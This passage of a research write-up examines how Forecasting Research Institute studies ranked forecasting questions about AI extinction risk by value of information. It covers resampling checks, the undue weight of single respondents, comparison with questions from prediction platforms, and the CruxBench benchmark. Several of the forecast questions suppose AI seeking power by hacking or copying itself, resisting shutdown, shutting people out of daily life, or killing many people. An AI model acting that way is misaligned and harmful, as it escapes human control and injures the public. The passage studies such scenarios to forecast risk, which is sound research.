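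Each camp had eleven people, so luck could account for much of the ranking. Rosenberg and colleagues tested the VOI rankings by repeatedly drawing new groups of eleven from the original participants, allowing the same person to be drawn more than once. In the concerned group, the growth question and the one about alignment researchers stayed near the top in nearly every draw. The skeptics' top question, on whether superforecasters would become more worried, ranked above each of the others in about 75% of draws, but the order of most of the lower-ranked questions was mainly due to chance.

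This analysis covers only VOI, so the VOD ranking has no equivalent check. The two versions of the evaluator question ranked first and second on POM VOD, which is somewhat reassuring, although the same people answered both.

More time to think could also change the sign of a question's POM VOD. When the concerned participants spent ten minutes on the "escalating warning shots" question, their median estimate of the risk after a "yes" was 37%. When they spent an hour, it fell to 17%, below their starting estimate. The question's POM VOD went from 1.0% to −0.9%, so it changed from a weakly convergent crux to a weakly divergent one.

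Wording was part of the problem. One question asked about peer-reviewed demonstrations that AI systems pursue subgoals such as gaining resources. A participant objected that the outcome depended entirely on who judged the demonstrations, which made the forecast "essentially meaningless". The question had no VOI for the median person in either camp, even though both camps thought the underlying issue was important. Other questions relied on judges whom only one side trusted. For example, a panel chosen by the concerned team would decide whether anyone had found a theoretical solution to alignment, and the median skeptic would have ignored its verdict.

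The evaluator question had problems too. A skeptic called James pointed out that models might have the three abilities only weakly, that the question didn't require them to harm anyone, and that a "yes" would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. Some concerned participants also found a "yes" partly reassuring, since it would show that evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time. The resolution criteria let the evaluating project decide what counts as effective and allow tests that closely simulate real conditions.

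Alex Lawsen, who commented on the report, raised the more general problem that forecasters may imagine different versions of a "yes". Someone who expects AI to be dangerous may imagine an alarming one, such as a system resisting a powerful government, while a skeptic imagines one that barely meets the criteria. Their conditional forecasts would then differ even if they would react identically to the same event. More precise wording would reduce this problem, but Rosenberg and colleagues don't expect it to disappear.

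### Forecasting other people's beliefs

For both the skeptics and the concerned participants, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants weren't planning simply to copy others' opinions, but reasoned that if people whose thinking they trust become more worried, something has probably happened that would worry them too. The median skeptic would learn nothing if alignment researchers changed their minds, and the concerned participants would learn much less from a change among superforecasters than from one among alignment researchers.

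Questions like these are practical because a survey in 2030 can settle them. They are less useful to someone deciding what to watch for, since the answer shows that opinions have changed but not what changed them.

FRI also estimated how much each camp should expect the other to learn, by recalculating VOI with one group's possible changes in belief and the other group's P(c). It describes this as early work on "counterpart credences". With the concerned group's probabilities, the evaluator question rises from eighth to second in the skeptics' ranking, and its median VOI becomes about 120 times as large. If the concerned participants are right about how likely such a finding is, the skeptics are underestimating how much they will learn.

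In the conditional trees study, the superforecasters gave their own forecasts and separately estimated what the concerned experts believed. This resembles reciprocal scoring, a method that rewards forecasters for predicting one another's judgments. Reciprocal scoring is useful for distant outcomes because other people's forecasts are available long before the outcome is. It doesn't test whether those forecasts are right, so a group that shares a mistake can score well by predicting it. Unlike reciprocal scoring, the study didn't reward accuracy, because McCaslin and colleagues paid a fixed sum for completing the survey.

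## Ranking a set of questions and testing the ranking

VOI is calculated from one person's forecasts, so ranking questions for a group means combining several people's scores. McCaslin and colleagues calculate POM VOI for each respondent and then take the mean. Averaging the forecasts first and then calculating POM VOI gives different results. The experts' top question has a mean POM VOI of 14.7%, but the group's average forecasts give only about 5%, probably because changes in opposite directions cancel out when averaged.

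They also report two checks on the mean. One is the z-score, which shows how many standard deviations a respondent's score for a question is above or below that person's own average. This corrects for people who give high scores to every question, which matters for the experts because each rated only three or six of the questions. But the z-score discards the size of the original score and depends on which other questions the person drew. If an expert drew three uninformative questions, one of them would still get a high z-score.

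The other check, "pairwise wins", counts how often each question scores higher than the others in a simulation that redraws the respondents at random many times.

FRI used medians in its adversarial collaboration and in the screening round, so its use of the mean here needs justifying. McCaslin and colleagues argue that in a very small group, one unusual answer may represent a real minority in the wider population, which a median would hide. That is a good reason to keep the answer, but one person's answer can't show whether that minority is one in eight or one in a hundred, and using the mean gives it a weight of one in eight.

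### The top questions for each group

The table lists mean POM VOI for the questions that scored highest with either group. The last two digits of FRI's own codes give the year by which the question resolves.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and a panel finds that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of a repeat (CX50) | 6.34% | not asked |
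| AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs (CX30) | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (VL30) | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power, for example by hacking or copying itself (ZA50) | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts think an extinction-level pathogen will become possible and fairly cheap to make (CQ30) | 1.37% | 0.18% |
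| Spending on AI computing is very high, experts think alignment is hard, and politicians pay little attention to safety (VL70) | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and, according to tests and safety researchers, aligned (CX70) | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| An AI system beats at least two of three graduate students in a two-hour exam before 2040 (a platform question) | 0.14% | 4.19% |

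The groups differ most on CX70, which ranks first for the experts but scores only 0.37% with the superforecasters. The experts gave it a 46% chance on average. A "yes" would raise their estimates of the risk by about half, while the superforecasters would lower theirs slightly. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that this is because the superforecasters took "no aligned AI by 2070" to mean that nobody had built such capable AI at all.

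The exam question and the pathogen question also change places. McCaslin and colleagues see a pattern in which both groups learn from questions about concrete harms, but only the experts learn much from questions about alignment. McCaslin and colleagues don't rule out chance, because each question had only four to six experts.

The experts learned more from questions resolving after 2030 (an average of 5.9%) than from those resolving by 2030 (0.63%; p = .043). This result holds if any one question or respondent is left out, so it is more robust than the ranking of individual questions.

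The aggregation rule changes the order considerably. Among the experts, VL70 ranks second by mean POM VOI but eighth of thirteen by z-score, and CX30 ranks first by z-score. The power-seeking question, ZA50, is the most consistent, ranking in the top four for both groups by either measure.

A comparison with the adversarial collaboration also suggests caution about CX30. The experts thought that AI shutting people out of ordinary life would nearly double the risk of extinction. Yet in the adversarial collaboration, which involved many of the same people, the concerned group's hour-long forecasts implied that escalating AI disasters would lower that risk. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that people may expect a weaker public reaction to administrative harms than to deaths, or that the few experts assigned CX30 happened to be pessimistic about how society would respond.

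### How much depends on one person

The forecaster whose one-in-200 event scored 25% was answering CX30. Without that response, the superforecasters' mean for the question falls from 3.55% to about 0.5%. If the other averages stayed the same, CX30 would rank fifth of the eight questions for 2030 instead of first. Three of the other seven respondents said the event wouldn't change their estimate, and one said they would lower theirs.

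Resampling doesn't solve this problem for CX50, which also depends on a single respondent. If the simulation draws seven people with replacement from the seven who answered, each person appears in about 66% of the samples. CX50 won 67% of its comparisons, roughly as expected if it won whenever that respondent was included and lost otherwise.

McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference in mean POM VOI between any two questions, among either the superforecasters or the experts. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, every p-value for the superforecasters was 1. The lowest p-value for the experts was .64, for the comparison between CX70 and the question about failing institutions and falling charitable giving, even though the two questions had means of 14.71% and 0.25%.

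The same superforecasters had made the one-minute screening forecasts about two months before the main survey, which allows a further test. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between a person's scores in the two rounds was 0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.31). The revenue question scored zero for every respondent in the screening round but came second in the main survey. The person who gave CX30 25% in the main survey had given it 1.8% in the screening round, when the wording was the same. This weakens the argument that the extreme answer represents a minority view, since the only person who held that view in the main survey hadn't held it in the screening round.

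The correlation was 0.99 for the questions about 2050 to 2070. Most of that agreement seems to come from one respondent giving CX50 an extreme score both times. Apart from CX50 and ZA50, the correlations for individual questions were only 0.1 to 0.4. Five of the eight respondents had correlations of at least 0.9 across their own answers, but each person rated at most six of these questions, so one repeated high score could also produce correlations that high.

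Respondents had more time in the main survey than in the screening round, and FRI changed the wording of a few questions, including the one about pathogens. The low correlation for 2030 may mean that one minute isn't enough time, in which case the screening round probably discarded some good questions. It could instead mean that people's scores vary a lot from one occasion to the next, and the final ranking would then vary too.

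### The comparison with popular questions

To find out whether the interviews were worth the effort, FRI compared thirteen of the resulting questions with ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. It chose the platform questions mainly by how many people had taken part, and limited the number written by well-known figures because they attract their own followers.

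Among questions resolving by about 2030, the interview questions had a mean POM VOI of about 1.2%, compared with 0.12% for the platform questions. McCaslin and colleagues describe the interview questions as nine times as informative (p = .025), although the rounded scores give a ratio closer to ten. Among questions resolving later, the interview questions scored eleven times as high, but the difference wasn't significant (p = .10).

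The extreme answers explain only part of the gap. Without the 25% response to CX30, the 2030 interview questions still average about 0.8%, more than six times the platform figure. Without CX50, the later interview questions average 0.6%, between four and five times the average for the later platform questions. Some of the popular questions were also clearly unrelated to extinction. The superforecasters expected to learn nothing from whether AI could make a full-length film or whether a language model could beat a top chess player.

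The larger problem is that FRI screened the interview questions partly for VOI, using forecasts from the same superforecasters who later rated them, but didn't screen the platform questions for VOI. The two interview questions FRI drew at random from the bottom half of the screening round scored 0.02% and 0.26%, about the same as the platform questions. So part of the interview questions' advantage probably comes from the screening. A fairer test would have put the roughly 265 AI questions FRI collected from platforms through the same one-minute screen and compared the best of each set.

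Seven or eight skeptics supplied all the ratings in this comparison. The experts rated only two platform questions, and they ranked one of them, the exam question, third of thirteen, above nearly all the questions from the interviews. The result might have been different if experts had done the rating.

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that platforms aren't trying to find questions with high VOI, so a deliberate attempt to find them should do better. They still think the result is useful to people who want forecasts for planning, because it suggests that choosing questions carefully is worth the effort. They add that platforms might do as well if they rewarded informative questions. A comparison with platforms that did so would be more useful to anyone deciding whether to pay for interviews, but nobody has run one.

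The interviews did produce questions on neglected subjects. Harms from AI made up 20% of the topic labels FRI gave to its interview questions, compared with 7% of those for platform questions. For alignment, the shares were 20% and 12%. A member of the team judged that existing platform questions fully or mostly covered only two of the experts' 31 ideas about alignment. This was one person's judgment, but it doesn't depend on anyone's VOI scores.

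### Why the scores do not add up

The five best questions in a ranking aren't necessarily the best set of five. If two questions nearly always have the same answer, someone who knows one answer learns almost nothing from the other, however high both scores are. The total for a pair is:

VOI(both) = VOI(first) + expected VOI(second, once the first answer is known)

The last term can also be larger than the second question's own score. Suppose a forecaster thinks a catastrophe is possible only if exactly one of two rival countries builds a certain weapon, because two armed countries would deter each other. Each country has an independent 50% chance of building it. The risk is 2% if exactly one does, so it is 1% overall. Learning whether one particular country builds the weapon leaves the risk at 1%, so each question has a VOI of zero. Learning the answers to both questions gives a POM VOI of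 12.5%.

To study combinations of questions, FRI asked seven superforecasters about CX30, CX50, ZA50 and CQ30 together. Four yes/no questions have sixteen possible sets of answers. Respondents estimated the probability of each set and the extinction risk if it came about. The probabilities had to add up to 100%, and the survey form showed respondents the overall risk their answers implied.

The group's average risk would be 10.7 times as high as before if all four events happened, and 0.3 times as high if none did. Multiplying the average relative risks from the separate questions (13.4, 23.2, 2.4 and 1.9) would give a factor of about 1,400, which would take the group's original 0.25% estimate well above 100%. The comparison isn't exact, because outliers inflate those separate averages. But the events also overlap, since an AI system that killed a million people might well be one that had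 sought power.

By the time of this survey in early 2024, the group's average estimate of the risk had risen to 0.94% because two people had raised theirs. One went from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, while the remaining five people kept the same estimates. McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether recent events or the exercise itself caused the increases.

The number of combinations doubles with each extra question, so ten questions would need 1,024 scenarios. FRI asked only the superforecasters, not the experts, to do this.

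### Measuring what people learned

All these scores rely on people predicting how they would react to news. The earliest interview questions will mostly resolve in 2030, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the participants for new estimates then. *CruxBench*, the September 2026 benchmark by Dai and colleagues, instead uses changes in belief that have already happened. It takes its ultimate questions from Polymarket, where people bet money on real events, and treats the market price as the probability of U.

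The procedure has four steps:

1. For each of 293 markets, Dai and colleagues pick a 30-day period at random. They give an AI model up to ten news articles from before the period and ask it for one crux that should resolve during it.
2. Another model decides whether the crux resolved and when. Human checkers agreed with it 92.6% of the time.
3. The researchers compare the average price in the 24 hours before that moment with the average in the 24 hours after, and calculate the KL divergence. A crux that can't be resolved scores zero.
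4. They average the results for each model.

This average estimates VOI if the price before a crux resolves equals the average of the prices that might follow. Dai and colleagues tested this condition on 2,088 crux resolutions and found that it held on average.

Because prices move all the time, Dai and colleagues use the average score for a randomly chosen hour in the same period as a baseline. This is 0.007 bits, equivalent to a move from 50% to about 55%. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits, equivalent to a move from 50% to about 57%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.014 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.013. Choosing the most informative hour in each period with hindsight would score 0.129, but part of that comes from noise and surprises no one could have predicted.

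Only those three of the eight models beat random timing at the 5% level, in one-sided tests that weren't corrected for testing eight models. A standard correction would require a p-value below .00625, and the p-values for Gemini and GPT-5.4 aren't that low.

The scores correlate at 0.90 with a general index of model capability. With eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.53 to 0.98, which is good evidence that more capable models write better cruxes. The correlation doesn't measure how much better the cruxes are, and the scores range only from 0.009 to 0.016 bits. The test excludes the newest models because their training data might include the outcomes.

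Dai and colleagues also tested whether the cruxes improved forecasts by giving three other models the answer to each crux and asking them to predict U. The average Brier score, a measure of squared error, fell from 0.198 to 0.176 with Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes. GPT-5.4's cruxes helped much less. Many of its high-scoring cruxes concerned announcements and statements of intent, which can move a market without being strong evidence of the final outcome.

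The main uncertainty is whether the crux caused the price change, since other news may arrive in the same two days. Timing also has a large effect on the score. After a jewel theft from the Louvre, one model generated a question on whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another generated one on whether they would arrest and charge a suspect. The arrests caused a 0.135-bit move in the market on whether any jewels would be returned. When the charges came four days later, traders had already taken account of most of the news, so the stricter question scored 0.002.

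This is an important difference from FRI's measure, which counts everything a forecaster expects to have learned by the time the answer is known. Years of company results will gradually show whether deep learning revenue keeps doubling, so a question about it could have a high VOI for FRI's respondents and still score close to zero on *CruxBench*.

To look for cruxes, a model given one prompt from *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) lists four to eight sub-questions and keeps those on which reasonable forecasters would disagree. This criterion is closer to VOD than to VOI, because a question can be very informative even if everyone gives it the same probability.

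### Whether the probabilities are any good

VOI also depends on P(c), and forecasters can be badly wrong about that. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 1% and would raise it to 2% if a crux happened. The crux's POM VOI is 0.14% if they give it a 2% chance of happening, but 1.9%, about thirteen times as high, if they give it a 20% chance.

The 2022 tournament provides some evidence on this kind of forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions whose answers were known by 2025. Four were about AI progress. Three of these were about test scores, and the fourth was about a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes of these four questions an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%.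 Superforecasters had given the Olympiad result a probability of 2.3%, and experts had given it 8.6%.

Superforecasters may therefore underestimate P(c) for questions about AI abilities, which would usually make those questions look less informative than they are. But four related outcomes over three years aren't much evidence, because one general surprise about language models could explain them all. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had no significant correlation with views on long-term risk, so the results don't show which group's ranking to prefer.

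In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that an AI system outranks superforecasters on questions taken from prediction platforms. AI models are therefore plausible sources of P(c), but this comparison doesn't test their estimates of extinction risk after a crux resolves.

FRI hoped that the public would provide larger samples. In August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues posted the ultimate question and four cruxes on Metaculus, along with questions linking them, and put the same cruxes on Manifold. Few people took part. By January 2025, sixteen people had answered the public version of CX30 on Metaculus, *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, and their combined forecast was 7.9%. Manifold's market of the same name had five traders in December 2025 and stood at 34%.

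On the public version of CX50, Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024), 22 forecasters gave a 69% chance that the response would be insufficient if the deaths occurred. The superforecasters' 6% on the original question was the chance of both the deaths and an insufficient response, so the two figures aren't comparable.

Calculating VOI also requires conditional forecasts. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* had only two traders in May 2026, and its prices were inconsistent. The risk of extinction was priced at 13% if deep learning revenue kept doubling and 5% if it didn't, which implies an overall risk between 5% and 13%. It was priced at 45% if developers shut down a power-seeking AI system and 13% if they didn't, which implies an overall risk between 13% and 45%. Both ranges can be right only if the overall risk is exactly 13%, which would require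 the revenue growth to be certain and the shutdown to be impossible. A year earlier, Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* had put the chance of a shutdown at 66%.
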